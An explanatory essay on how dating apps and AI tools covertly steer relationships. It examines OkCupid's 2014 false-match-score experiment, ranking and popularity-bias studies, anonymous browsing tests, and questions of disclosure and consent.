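# How AI systems covertly steer human relationships, and what limits should apply

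## What covert steering of relationships means

Software steers relationships when it influences whom people meet, keep in touch with or drop by choosing what they see, read or hear about one another. The steering is covert when the people affected do not know that it is happening, do not know its aim, or have been told something false about it. An everyday example is a dating app that shows a user twenty profiles out of several thousand available. The user can reject any of the twenty but has no say over the rest, and the app does not show who they were or why it left them out.

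Parsons (2021), in *Making Your Match*, an article for the Computer History Museum, compares dating apps with a bar, where there are fewer people to choose from but anyone can see and talk to anyone else. On an app, the filtering starts with the first swipe, the gesture that accepts or rejects a profile. Users don't know how the app will interpret their swipes or whom it will recommend as a result, so they guess. In Parsons's informal survey of friends and friends of friends, one respondent reported that a single swipe on an Asian man filled the feed with Asian men. Tinder says its algorithm stores no information about race. The respondent may have noticed a real pattern but misjudged its cause, and had no way to check either.

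People steered each other's relationships long before there were apps. Michael Rosenfeld, a Stanford sociologist who studies how couples meet, says in Stanford News' *Meeting online has become the most popular way U.S. couples connect* (2019) that in 2009 most people still met partners through a friend. Even those who used dating sites asked friends to help with their profiles and screen candidates. Operation Match, the first US computer dating service, began in 1965 and used an IBM 7090 to pair people based on questionnaires. A friend who makes an introduction also passes over everyone else, but the person being introduced knows who made the choice, can usually guess the motive, and can ask. An app user gains a far larger pool of candidates, which Rosenfeld considers an enormous advantage, but loses most of that knowledge.

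### How software steers, and what a company can hide

Software steers relationships in three ways. It can choose whom a user sees, as Tinder's Chemistry feature does by suggesting profiles tailored to the user's interests (ABC News, *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano*, 2026). It can describe people to each other. For example, the AI matchmaker on an app called Known sent one user a match with a written summary of why the pair could be compatible, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). It can also speak for users or advise them as they talk to each other, as when a chatbot drafts an opening message or explains what a reply probably meant.

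Dating apps use different ranking methods to choose whom to show, and that choice determines who gets a chance at all. Descriptions and advice affect people who already have that chance. They also apply to more relationships, since a chatbot can comment on a twenty-year marriage as easily as on a first date. A single service may combine these methods. Marie Lansley, a San Francisco resident who tried Known, talked to its AI voice for about fifteen minutes about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later, she received a match and a summary together. He was not her type, and she did not want to pay $15 to meet him.

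Lansley knew that a machine was choosing. Steering can be open in that respect and hidden in others, because a company can conceal three separate things.

The most basic thing a user may not know is that steering happens at all. The woman with the twenty profiles may believe that she is looking at whoever lives nearest, or at the newest members. Or she may know that the app selects people but be mistaken about its goal. She assumes that it looks for someone she could live with, but the company may have tuned it to produce replies, longer sessions or paid subscriptions. Her aim and the company's overlap a good deal, since an app that never produced a decent date would lose its customers, but they conflict when a subscriber finds a partner and stops paying.

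Steering can also be covert in a particular instance. Even a user who knows that the app ranks people, and why, cannot tell that a given person is missing from tonight's twenty profiles, or that the fourteenth is there because the company is testing something. Some of this is unavoidable, because no company could explain thousands of omissions every evening. It is more serious when the instance departs from what users have reason to expect. If the terms of service state only that the app uses algorithms to suggest people, users learn that steering exists, but not its goal or how it affected any one match.

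Some deception on dating apps comes from users rather than the software. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) opens with a Chicago woman whose Hinge match had overstated his height and invented a job. He deceived her, and the app only relayed what he claimed. If the app had written the false profile or altered a true one, the software would have been steering her. This distinction is getting harder to draw because Hinge now offers AI tools that give users feedback on their profiles.

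### Disclosure, consent and the other person

Disclosure means telling people that software is steering them, and how or why. Consent means that they agree to it and could have refused. Either can occur without the other. An app that announces "AI chooses your matches" but provides no way to switch the feature off has disclosed a good deal without getting users' consent. A user who ticked a box years ago accepting "research to improve the service" has agreed to something, at least on paper, but doesn't know when the research takes place or what it involves. The distinction matters for the dispute over nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that predictably alter behaviour without removing options. Informing people about a nudge may not resolve the objection that they never gave permission for it.

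A user's consent also covers only the user. Lansley consults ChatGPT and Claude, two general-purpose chatbots, for help starting conversations on dating apps. She knows she is getting help, but the man who reads her message doesn't unless she tells him. In the following sections, "the other person" means someone like him, whose relationship with a user the software steers but who does not use the software and has not agreed to anything. On a dating app, both people have at least accepted the company's terms, but a chatbot's user can involve a husband, sister or colleague who has never opened it.

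The effect of disclosure depends a good deal on who the other person is. Clara Sullivan, a 22-year-old student quoted by ABC News, said she would not reply to a potential partner if she knew that AI had written the messages, so the conversation would continue only as long as she did not know. Mason Naung, 25, could see the use of AI for an opening line but would consider anything further a small red flag. Dani Cohen, 27, would rather receive an AI-written farewell than have someone she had dated vanish. Three people's predictions of their own reactions are weak evidence of what they would actually do, and no evidence of how many others feel the same. But they do show that a user cannot safely assume the other person would not mind.

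### How many couples meet online

In the newest survey, YouGov (2026) asked 1,882 Britons on 9 and 10 July 2026 how they met their current or most recent partner. Work and mutual friends were the most common answers. Dating apps accounted for one in nine relationships, rising to about one in five among people in their thirties. The share is almost certainly higher among couples who met recently, because the total includes long-standing relationships as well as new ones. Almost half of Britain's current relationships have lasted more than twenty years, so they began before smartphones.

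American data show the same gap between all couples and younger ones. Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 10% of partnered US adults had met their partner on a dating site or app, compared with one in five of those aged 18 to 29. The share was 24% among lesbian, gay and bisexual adults in committed relationships.

For new couples, the best-known source is the survey that Rosenfeld runs with Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen. About 39% of heterosexual couples who got together around the time of the 2017 survey had met online, compared with 22% of those who got together around 2009. "Online" includes social media and forums as well as dating apps. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) lists two later rounds, which went back to the 3,510 people surveyed in 2017 and drew no new sample. Of those people, 2,107 answered in 2020 and 1,722 in spring 2022.

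The popular claim that most couples now meet online comes from those follow-ups. The Cato Institute's *What If Smartphones Aren’t Killing Romance — but Saving It?* cites them for the statement that more than half of new US couples in 2021 met that way. But the blogger nuancepill's year-by-year breakdown, in *Are most couples meeting online now*, shows the share dropping to 23–24% in the two readings after 2017, then jumping to 66% in 2020 and slipping to 58% in 2021. Real habits seldom change that abruptly, and the sample was small. Only about 37 respondents had met a partner in 2020 or 2021, so chance alone could shift a share near 60% by some 16 percentage points in either direction. The pandemic had also closed off most other ways to meet. Kuperberg, in *Hooking up, dating, and romantic relationship formation in college, 2019–2024*, reports that students too met partners online more often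 at its height.

A separate national survey from August 2022, which nuancepill also analysed, gave lower figures. Of the 112 people in it who had met their partner within the past year, 26% had done so through a dating site or app, and the share was 27–30% among those who had met one to five years earlier. Its question was narrower than the Stanford one, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. A Swiss study of 413 recent couples put the share who met online at about 25% in 2017–18. The last Stanford figure based on a fresh national sample is 39% for 2017, and even that may be somewhat high. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that between a quarter and two fifths of new American couples meet online.

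Counting couples understates how many people have had their choices filtered, since most dates don't lead to a relationship. In a poll of 2,012 US adults in January 2026, SSRS's *Online Dating 2026* (2026) found that 37% had ever used a dating site or app, though only 6% were using one then. Half of those who had ever used one, or nearly a fifth of all US adults, had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there.

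AI was spreading through the dating business in 2026. Marketplace reported in December that apps including Hinge and Grindr hoped AI matchmakers, live events and premium subscriptions would win back users. Outside the apps, people most often used AI for dating by having a general chatbot draft messages to potential partners and interpret the replies, according to ABC News.

### What a randomised experiment can show

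None of these surveys can establish what the software changed. Interracial marriage in the United States did increase after Tinder's app appeared, as the company has pointed out, but the rate had already been rising for fifty years, and Parsons notes that the figures do not prove that any dating service caused the increase. If Tinder did contribute, it may have done so simply by introducing people from outside each other's social circles, regardless of its algorithm.

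Comparisons between couples have the same weakness. The Institute for Family Studies' *Couples around the world who met in real life are happier* describes an international study in which people who had met their partners offline were on average more satisfied and reported more intimacy, passion and commitment. Rosenfeld's team, however, found that the success of a relationship did not depend on whether it began online. Even if the two findings agreed, they would not show whether the way couples met affected their relationships. People who use dating apps may have fewer friends nearby or have been divorced, and either could affect a later relationship.

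A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. Suppose a company takes 20,000 users, randomly picks half to receive a new kind of match, and changes nothing for the other half. Because the choice is random, the two groups will be very nearly alike in age, looks, loneliness and even traits that nobody thought to measure. Now suppose that 12% of the users with new matches get into a conversation, against 10% of the rest. With 10,000 people in each group, luck would very rarely produce a gap that large, and the new matches are the only systematic difference that could explain it. With 100 people in each group, luck could easily produce the same gap.

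The company has learned only the average effect. The new matches produced about 200 extra conversations, but nobody can say which 200, and some users may have lost a conversation they would have had. The result also covers only what the company counted. Companies can easily log conversations within a week, but they usually don't measure whether anyone was happier two years later. A result from one app in one year may not hold for another app or year, and no result, however large, can settle whether the company was entitled to run the test.

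Users in a dating experiment also compete for other members' limited attention, so a change for one group can affect the other, which is not a problem in most drug trials. If the new matches lead the first half of users to write more often to popular members, those members have less time for messages from the second half. The experiment then makes the comparison group do worse, and the gap between the halves exaggerates the effect of giving everyone the new feature.

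The experiment is also a form of steering. Users in the first half met people they would not otherwise have met, because a company wanted to learn something. If it told them nothing, they did not know that a test was running, what it was for, or which matches came from it.

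## OkCupid's false compatibility scores

The dating site OkCupid drew about four million visitors a month in 2014. On 28 July that year, its co-founder and president, Christian Rudder, published a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, describing three tests on users who had not known about them. In one, the site hid every profile photo for seven hours. In another, it showed some profiles without their text. In the third, which drew the most serious objections, OkCupid took pairs of users whom its formula rated a 30% match and told them that they were a 90% match. It also told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched.

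OkCupid's records showed that pairs with high scores talked for longer and swapped contact details more often. But users could see the scores, so Rudder had reason to ask whether high-scoring pairs got on only because the site had told them they would. To find out, OkCupid had to display scores that differed from the ones it computed.

### How OkCupid computed the match percentage

The score came from multiple-choice questions about habits, beliefs and preferences. According to OkCupid's *Calculating Match Percentages* (2012), users answered each question, chose the answers they would accept from a partner, and rated how much the question mattered to them. A question was worth 0 points if the user called it irrelevant, 1 if a little important, 10 if somewhat important, 50 if very important and 250 if mandatory.

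OkCupid's own example compares two people, here called Ana and Ben, on two questions. Ana is very organised and has never cheated on a partner. Ben is averagely tidy and has cheated. Ana considers it very important (50 points) that a partner is at least averagely tidy, and a little important (1 point) that he has never cheated. Ben meets only the first wish, so he earns 50 of her 51 points, or 98%. Ben would like a partner who is averagely tidy (1 point) and has never cheated (10 points). Ana meets only the second wish, because she is tidier than average, so she earns 10 of his 11 points, or 91%. The formula multiplies the two shares and takes the square root, which gives a compatibility score of 94%.

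Rudder explained in a talk, transcribed on Amara, that OkCupid avoided a simple average because affection has to be mutual. If Ana suited Ben perfectly but he did not suit her at all, an average would give 50%, while OkCupid's formula would give zero.

The site then subtracted a margin of error equal to one divided by the number of questions both people had answered. Ana and Ben share two questions, so they lose 50 points and see a score of about 44%. To see a score of 90%, a pair therefore needed at least ten shared questions, and more than ten unless their answers fitted perfectly.

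A low score could conceal a good deal of agreement. Suppose two people give answers the other accepts on fifteen questions that both call somewhat important, but disagree about having children, which both call mandatory. Each earns 150 of the other's 400 points, and after OkCupid subtracts a margin of error, they see a score of about 31%. If OkCupid had shown them 90% instead, it would have overruled the one answer that each had called mandatory. They could still have found the disagreement by reading each other's answers, but the score was partly meant to make that unnecessary.

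### What the false scores changed

The fullest version of the test covered pairs with a computed match of 30%, 60% or 90%, and the site showed each pair one of those three numbers at random. The displayed score was therefore wrong two-thirds of the time, as the sociologist Lisa Wade noted in a summary of the test (2014). Users could still see the photos, profile text and answers.

The false scores had a modest effect on first messages. *OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016), an article on the American Mathematical Society's graduate student blog, reports that among pairs with a true match of 30%, users had a 14.2% chance of sending a first message when they saw the true score and a 16.9% chance when they saw 90%. The gap was wider for real conversations, which OkCupid defined as an exchange of four messages. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* reported how often pairs got that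 far. Refinery29 (2014) gave the same figures for the two misled groups and described them as the odds that a single message would turn into a conversation.

| Computed match | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Showing a badly matched pair a false 90% score raised their chance of a conversation by seven percentage points. Among pairs shown 30%, well-matched pairs were six points more likely to have a conversation than badly matched ones. Well-matched pairs talked more whichever score they saw, so the formula had some value of its own. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", though pairs who were well matched and also saw a high score did best.

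The 10% and 17% figures are not fully comparable because they include only people who had already written, and the displayed score influenced who wrote. Someone who contacts a 30% match may be unusually keen, or may write to everybody. Multiplying the chance that someone wrote by the chance that the message led to a conversation avoids this problem. By that measure, the false score roughly doubled the number of conversations between bad matches, from about 1.4 to about 2.9 for every hundred chances to write.

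Rudder's post gave no sample sizes or significance tests. The only indication of scale is his mention of "five-hundred or so people who sent messages" in an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*. If they sent one message each and were spread evenly over the nine combinations of computed and displayed score, each combination had about 55 messages. The 10% and 17% would then represent five or six conversations and nine, and luck alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. If all 500 belonged to the two groups being compared, luck would produce it only about 2% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, which is believable because it appears in both rows of the table and in first messages, and because Rudder saw the same pattern, with noisier data, in exchanges of contact details.

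The test is evidence that a stated score changes behaviour. Users had reason to trust the number, and one commenter on Wade's article said they believed the false scores because the true ones had usually proved right.

Rudder went further and wrote that, as far as OkCupid could measure, suggestion caused people to like each other, but an exchange of four messages cannot show that. Jennifer, a user who commented on Rudder's post, had sat through two-hour dates with people who bored her, hoping things would improve because their match scores were above 90%. She had also sent polite messages afterwards to people she felt nothing for. A high score may make people persist with someone they don't much like, and OkCupid would have logged that as success. It did not report whether the pairs in its experiment met, enjoyed the date or stayed together.

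### Rudder's defence and the objection to lying

Rudder argued that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any time. "That's how websites work," he wrote. He was right that the practice was common, and LinkedIn's tests on the connections of 20 million people were far larger than his. An article in The Conversation defended him, arguing that a site that tests its ideas is better than one that relies on guesses, and praised OkCupid for publishing the results.

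Rudder also argued that testing the formula upheld users' trust. If the formula had been worse than random, he reasoned, OkCupid would have been unknowingly misleading millions of people, and ruling that out did only minor harm to a small group. In a radio interview published as *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), he agreed that the company had run the test for its own benefit rather than for the public good.

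Most critics could accept all this and still object to the false scores. In an ordinary A/B test, a randomised experiment on users, a site can try two matching formulas and present each score as its honest estimate. Here OkCupid displayed scores that it knew its formula had not produced, about what people had come to the site to learn. Mangalindan (2014), in the Fortune article *OKCupid*, called this "outright deception". Theories of manipulation differ on hidden nudges, but a deliberate false statement is an easier case.

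Rudder replied that nobody knew whether the 30% was right, and that random scores might have turned out better. He may be right about compatibility, but users who saw 90% understood it as the formula's result, and OkCupid knew the formula had given 30%.

The most developed defence came from Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), she explains an argument that she and Christopher Chabris had made in the newspaper, where they included OkCupid among their examples of misguided outrage. If an employer could properly send all staff a standard letter about their retirement savings, or send them all a letter that adds what colleagues their age are saving, they argue that it should also be acceptable to send each letter to half the staff and learn which one helps. People tend to object to the experiment while accepting either untested policy,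 which Meyer calls the A/B illusion.

Her argument depends on both policies being acceptable if applied to everyone, and OkCupid's false scores fail that condition. It would have been wrong for the company to show a 90% score to every pair who matched at 30%. A placebo is a closer comparison, and Rudder used the word himself. It would be wrong for a doctor to give all patients sugar pills and call them medicine, but a trial can give them to some patients who have agreed to take that chance.

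Alex Goldman, one of the WNYC hosts, similarly suggested that OkCupid could have emailed 500 users, asked whether they would join an unspecified experiment on their results, and explained it afterwards. Rudder answered that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, and that agreeing to an unspecified test is hardly informed consent. Both points have some merit. Telling users which scores were false would have ruined the test, and even a general warning might have made them more sceptical. But users could at least have refused, and randomly assigning those who agreed would still have given a fair comparison.

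OkCupid could also have hidden the score from some pairs, much as it hid photos and text in its other tests. If well-matched pairs still talked more without seeing their scores, the formula worked. This test would have answered the question Rudder said he was worried about, though it would not have measured the effect of a false score.

Rudder also played down the possible harm, telling WNYC that the worst outcome was probably "a stale conversation". Yet he told Time, for *Facebook Isn't the Only Website Running Experiments on Human Beings*, that even a mundane change to the site affects whom people date and, he was sure, in some cases whom they marry. If so, a false 30% score could keep someone from finding a partner. Goldman raised the danger that an inflated score could hide a worrying answer to one of the match questions, which asked whether anyone is ever obliged to have sex. Rudder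 said it was one question among thousands.

Carmody, in *The problem with OKCupid is the problem with the social web*, considered the people shown to others as matches. They had written profiles and answered questions on the understanding that the site would present them honestly. Each user in the test was also shown as a match to someone else, and the site misrepresented them to that stranger.

### What telling users afterwards could repair

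Once the test ended, OkCupid told users their correct match percentages. Researchers call this debriefing, and it is common after studies involving deception. According to Rudder, the notice named the other person, gave the correct score and explained that the old one had been wrong because of a test. Dating site users normally learn far less about any single recommendation.

The notice may not have reached everyone who was misled. Rudder's post says "the users" were notified, but in the interview with Zwillich he specified every user who had sent a message under a false score. Most people never sent one. Even when bad matches were shown as 90%, about 83% of the chances to write passed without a message. Users who ignored a false 90% lost little. Those who saw a false 30% and moved on from someone the formula considered an excellent match had more reason to complain, and by this account they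 were never told. A commenter named Miriam wrote under the post that she felt betrayed because she had turned down many men over their scores, but she had no way of knowing whether any of those scores had been false.

Correcting false information can also affect a relationship. When OkCupid restored its photos after the seven-hour test, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations they had started without photos, and Rudder reported that those conversations "melted away". Two people who were getting on well under a false 90% score might likewise have lost interest when they learned that the real figure was 30%, although the score was only a rough guide. OkCupid published nothing about what happened to pairs after it notified them of their real scores.

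Debriefing gives people accurate information only after they have lost the chance to refuse. For that reason Meyer, who defends some experiments without consent, also wants people with less at stake to review such experiments beforehand. When Goldman asked about hiring an ethicist, Rudder joked about paying someone "to wring his hands all day" and then said the company had not considered it.

### Facebook's experiment and the consent rules

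Rudder wrote his post in response to anger over a Facebook study published the month before. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their mood would change. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. The study was vastly larger than OkCupid's, and its measured effects were tiny. Facebook hid genuine posts, which people could still find on their friends' pages, and did not make any up.

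Both companies avoided the Common Rule, the US policy that generally requires informed consent and ethics board approval for federally funded research on people. Facebook was not bound by it because it is a private company. Two of the paper's three authors had been at Cornell University, but Cornell's board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended publishing the paper but worried that users had not properly consented or been able to opt out. OkCupid ran its test as ordinary business and reported it on a blog. Its user agreement allowed it to use personal data for research and analysis, which is not the same as permission to tell users something false.

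James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, argues in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) that this arrangement invites "IRB laundering", in which a university hands enough of a study to a company to escape its institutional review board. He also thought both companies had broken a 2002 Maryland statute that extends the federal requirements to research without federal funding. According to MediaPost, he and his colleague Henry wrote to the state's attorney general that researchers must describe their experiments, disclose the risks and let people opt out.

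Facebook said neither the federal rule nor the Maryland law applied, and OkCupid did not immediately comment, according to *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News. The attorney general promised only to review the allegations.

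## How dating apps rank people and what the ranking changes

OkCupid's test changed the score shown beside a person the user could already see. An app can also influence users without showing a score, by picking a few profiles out of thousands and ordering them. Users cannot correct for people the app never shows them, whereas they can ignore a score they distrust.

### From filters to an ordered list

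Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) had access to the algorithm of a large US dating app, which they describe but do not name in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*. The app had about 800,000 active users and showed each of them between three and nine profiles a day, usually three.

New members told the app their age, height, race, religion, education and location, and what they would accept in a partner. The app first filtered out candidates who didn't meet the user's criteria or whose criteria the user didn't meet. It then removed anyone the user had already seen.

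To order the people who remain, an app needs to estimate how likely one user is to like another, which it learns from past likes and refusals. The researchers based their estimates on both people's characteristics and on how those compared, such as the age gap or a shared religion. They also used an attractiveness score, the share of people shown a profile who liked it.

A match needs a like from each side, so an app can estimate the chance of one by multiplying the probabilities that each person would like the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the app is choosing whom to show first to a user called Amira. It estimates that she would like Bruno with probability 0.6 but that he would like her with probability only 0.05, so the chance of a match is 0.03. She is less likely to like Carl, at 0.3, but he would like her with probability 0.4, so the chance is 0.12. An app that ranks by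 the chance of a match would therefore show her Carl before Bruno.

| Candidate | Amira likes him | He likes Amira | Chance of a match | Minutes she spends in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Carl | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Dev | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5 |

Bruno comes first if the app ranks by Amira's taste, Carl if it ranks by the chance of a match, and Dev if it ranks by time spent in the app. Amira sees one man at the top and cannot tell which rule put him there.

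Multiplying the probabilities assumes that neither person's decision affects the other's, given what the app knows about both. That is reasonable when users cannot see who has already liked them. If Bruno has already liked Amira's profile, only her decision remains, and the chance of a match rises from 0.03 to 0.6. Carl is a poor choice for tonight if he seldom opens the app. In the researchers' Houston data, women logged in on about 37% of days and men on about 54%.

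### A week in Houston

From 19 to 25 August 2020, the app used the researchers' ranking in Houston and kept its own in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth. Rios and colleagues compared each city's results with those from the week before.

| City | Likes, week before | Likes, test week | Matches, week before | Matches, test week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 11,083 | 10,091 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 11,440 | 11,243 | 901 | 836 |
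| Dallas–Fort Worth | 15,067 | 14,796 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

The new ranking raised matches in Houston by at least 27%, or about 27 a day, compared with the other two cities. In a second test, in Austin, the gain was also at least 27%.

Likes in Houston fell by 9%, although users saw almost as many profiles as before. A match had taken nearly sixteen likes, and now took about eleven. Users were seeing fewer people they wanted and more who wanted them, as Amira would if the app moved Carl above Bruno. Many users would probably accept that trade, but they did not choose it themselves. A match only lets two people talk, and the results do not cover dates or relationships.

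Nearly all of the increase in matches came from likes that users gave and received within the test week, which suggests that the new ranking did not simply use up a stock of old likes. It did show users more people who had already liked them, and most matches came about that way. But the number of matches in each week that drew on likes from before that week barely changed, at 415 in the earlier week and 403 in the test week. The gain is also impressive because the new method chose only 38% of the profiles, while the company's own rules dictated the rest. Still, two one-week tests in Texas are weak evidence about whether the gain would last for months.

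The method also relied on the finding that a new match makes a user less likely to like the next person. Until 17 May 2019, the app showed users someone who had liked them only if that person had logged in within the past 45 days. It then dropped this condition, and some users began to see people who had liked them but had since stopped using the app. Liking one of these people produced an instant match. The researchers compared 6,412 users who saw such profiles with 8,398 similar users who had also been liked by people no longer using the app, but whom the app could not show those profiles, for example because the people had moved away. Each extra match lowered the probability that a user would like the next person by between 3.2% and 6.3%. People with a new match may have less time for another conversation, or may feel hopeful enough to be choosy.

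The researchers therefore designed their ranking to hold back some likely matches from users who had just had several matches. In simulations, this accounted for about a fifth of the improvement, and better estimates of mutual interest accounted for the rest.

The same finding shows a drawback of the app's 2019 change. Within three days of a match, users could not tell whether the other person was still active, so a match with someone who had left the app made them less willing to like people who were still there.

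### Who gets shown less

An app that ranks by likes will tend to favour people everyone likes. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, a journal article by Çeldir, Soo-Haeng Cho and Hyeunjung Hwang, measured this on a major South Korean app. The work also appears in Çeldir's *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023). The data covered 198,857 men and 39,939 women over fifteen months. The app showed each user two people a day, and users rated those they saw from 1 to 5. Each extra point in a person's average rating was associated with 64% more appearances to other users, after controlling for sex, age and several other traits.

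This correlation does not prove that the app used the ratings in its ranking. A ranking trained on clicks could produce the same pattern, because popular people are a safe guess when an app knows little about a user's taste. But the company also had a financial reason to favour popular people. It charged users for opening a profile and for sending a message, but not for accepting a message.

Çeldir built a mathematical model of that incentive. In the model, the app sets what share of the women it shows to men comes from the more popular half. A man messages a woman if the value of a match, multiplied by his chance of being accepted, exceeds the value of staying single plus the price of the message. A woman accepts if the value of matching with him exceeds the value of staying single plus the bother of a crowded inbox.

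Let *q* stand for how much more attractive the popular women are and α for how much choosier they are, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The app earns most by favouring popular women whenever α is below 2/(2*q* + 1). If *q* is 0.5, that limit is 1, so the app favours them unless α is at its maximum. If *q* is close to 1, the limit drops to about two-thirds. When α is above the limit, men stop writing to women they expect to reject them, and the app earns more by showing other women. An app designed to maximise matches would generally favour popular women less, because a rejected message earns money but doesn't produce a match.

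The researchers then simulated fifteen months of activity using probabilities estimated from the real data. They defined users as popular if their ratings were above average for their sex. The totals below include simulated approaches by both men and women.

| Ranking rule | Popular share of women shown | Popular share of men shown | Messages sent | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most revenue | 69% | 68% | 661,332 | 126,088 |
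| Most matches | 52% | 66% | 551,485 | 157,288 |
| Random | 45% | 43% | 278,970 | 52,203 |

Ranking for revenue produced a fifth fewer matches than ranking for matches. It also gave less popular women, who were 55% of the women, only 31% of the appearances. Less popular men did badly under both rules. In the real data, popular men were only slightly choosier than other men, so showing them often still led to matches. Popular women, however, turned down far more people than other women did.

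The journal article concludes that some bias against unpopular users can increase both revenue and matches. It does so compared with random choice, but that is an easy rule to beat because it ignores everyone's taste. The simulation did not test an app that shares out appearances more equally while still choosing carefully whom to show to whom. It also drew users' decisions from the same estimated probabilities that the rankings relied on, so wherever those estimates were too high, the rankings' results included matches that real users would not have made. Finally, it counted only total matches, so it does not show how many went to less popular people.

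*Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2024) points out that this matters more in dating than in shopping because the people being listed are also customers. One remedy is to make every recommendation mutual, so an app that shows Amira to Bruno must also show Bruno to Amira. If Bruno sees ten profiles, only those ten people see him. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) notes that this rule limits how often the app can show popular users but does not guarantee that it will show unpopular users to anyone.

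Some of the inequality comes from users themselves. Topinkova and Diviak (2025, *It takes two to tango*) found a steep hierarchy of desirability on a Czech app, where men pursued women more desirable than themselves. But they measured desirability by the number of interested swipes a person received, which also depends on how often the app shows that person.

### Anonymous browsing

Besides ranking people, many dating sites affect who notices whom by telling users who has looked at their profile. *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating* (Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised experiment on a large North American dating site. The experiment gave 50,000 of 100,000 new users a free month of anonymous browsing, which the site normally sold as part of a premium package. Their visits no longer appeared in other people's lists of recent visitors.

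Anonymity led women to look at 14% more profiles and men to look at 8% more. Yet women ended the month with 14.1% fewer matches, an average of 3.5 compared with 4.1. Men's matches also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

A visible profile visit hints at interest. A man who sees that a woman has looked at his profile may look at hers and write to her. Women who browsed anonymously received an average of 0.25 messages each from men whose profiles they had already visited, compared with 0.63 for other women. Anonymous users of both sexes lost around a fifth or a quarter of the matches that the other person would have started. Women depended on those matches, while men started most of theirs themselves. Anonymous users had fewer matches, and the matches they had were no better.

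The users did not know they were in an experiment. They had received the ability to browse unseen, which the site sold as an advantage but which on average put women at a disadvantage. A notice explaining the feature would have been true but would have left out its most important effect, which nobody could have predicted with confidence before the experiment.

Such features can change who pairs up as well as how many people do. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports another field experiment, which let some users see for free whether a potential partner was interested in them. The platform usually made this costly to find out. Those users matched with people less similar to themselves.

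### How well software can predict attraction

None of these gains required software to predict who would suit whom. In *Is romantic desire predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) tested whether machine learning could predict whom single people would desire in two speed-dating studies. Participants completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences before meeting.

The researchers split desire into three parts: how much a person tends to desire others, how desirable others tend to find that person, and compatibility. If Amira is hard to please and Bruno is popular with nearly everyone, both facts help predict how she will rate him. Compatibility is any special liking she has for Bruno beyond what those facts would predict. The software could predict the first two parts, but no combination of the questionnaire answers predicted compatibility. Joel told ScienceBlog that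 this kind of attraction "may be difficult or impossible to predict" until the pair have met.

The software in the Korean study was far better at predicting behaviour, but not necessarily because it detected compatibility. Given a random profile that a woman had opened and a random profile that a woman (usually a different woman) had left unopened, it would rate the first as likelier to be opened about 91% of the time. It could score well simply by knowing which men were popular and which women opened a lot of profiles. The Houston ranking, too, could produce more matches by steering people away from those who were likely to reject them, without finding any special compatibility. However, Joel and her colleagues tested questionnaires, and an app with thousands of a user's past choices, made while looking at photos, may detect some individual taste that a questionnaire misses.

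Later research suggests that most of the useful information appears once people have a specific person in mind. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a study by Eastwick and colleagues that followed 208 single people for seven months as they reported on 1,065 potential partners. What participants said about a potential partner explained more of their romantic interest than general facts about themselves, such as personality. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* used three sets of speed-dating data and found that impressions recorded straight after a date helped predict what happened later. Compatibility therefore seems to be real and detectable within minutes of meeting, but hard to detect from two profiles.

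*Love First, Know Later* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by simulating the meeting. Two language models each play one person, working from a written description. In every round, each model generates a private feeling and a spoken reply, but receives only the other's reply. A third model, given ten examples of real outcomes, then reads the conversation and rates the couple from 0 to 10. The approach is ingenious, but the simulation relies only on the descriptions. If attraction depends on something they lack, more conversation between the models will not supply it. The same doubt applies to the summary the app Known wrote for Marie Lansley, explaining why she and a stranger could be compatible.

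### Race as the hard case

A ranking that learns from likes will also learn any racial pattern in them. The Houston estimates included both people's race and the combination of the two. If men of one group have seldom liked Black women, a ranking built on those likes will show a Black woman to fewer men in that group. Some of the men who aren't shown her would have liked her, and neither she nor they will find out.

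Coffee Meets Bagel, an app that limits how many profiles users see each day, suggested people of the same ethnicity even to users who had stated no ethnic preference. An app can defend this by arguing that if users who say they have no preference mostly like people of their own ethnicity, such suggestions will lead to more matches.

People's likes can misrepresent their preferences, however, when the app chooses whom they see. Suppose it shows a woman 90 men of her own ethnicity and ten other men, and she likes one in ten of each group. Counting her likes would suggest a strong preference for her own ethnicity, nine to one, although she liked both groups at the same rate. The app could compare rates instead, but ten men are too few to give a reliable rate for the second group, and it could learn more only by showing her more of them.

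Hutson, Taft, Barocas and Levy argue in *Debiasing Desire* (2018) that platforms should counter racial bias. Apps already influence whom people meet, so leaving a biased pattern in place is also a design decision.

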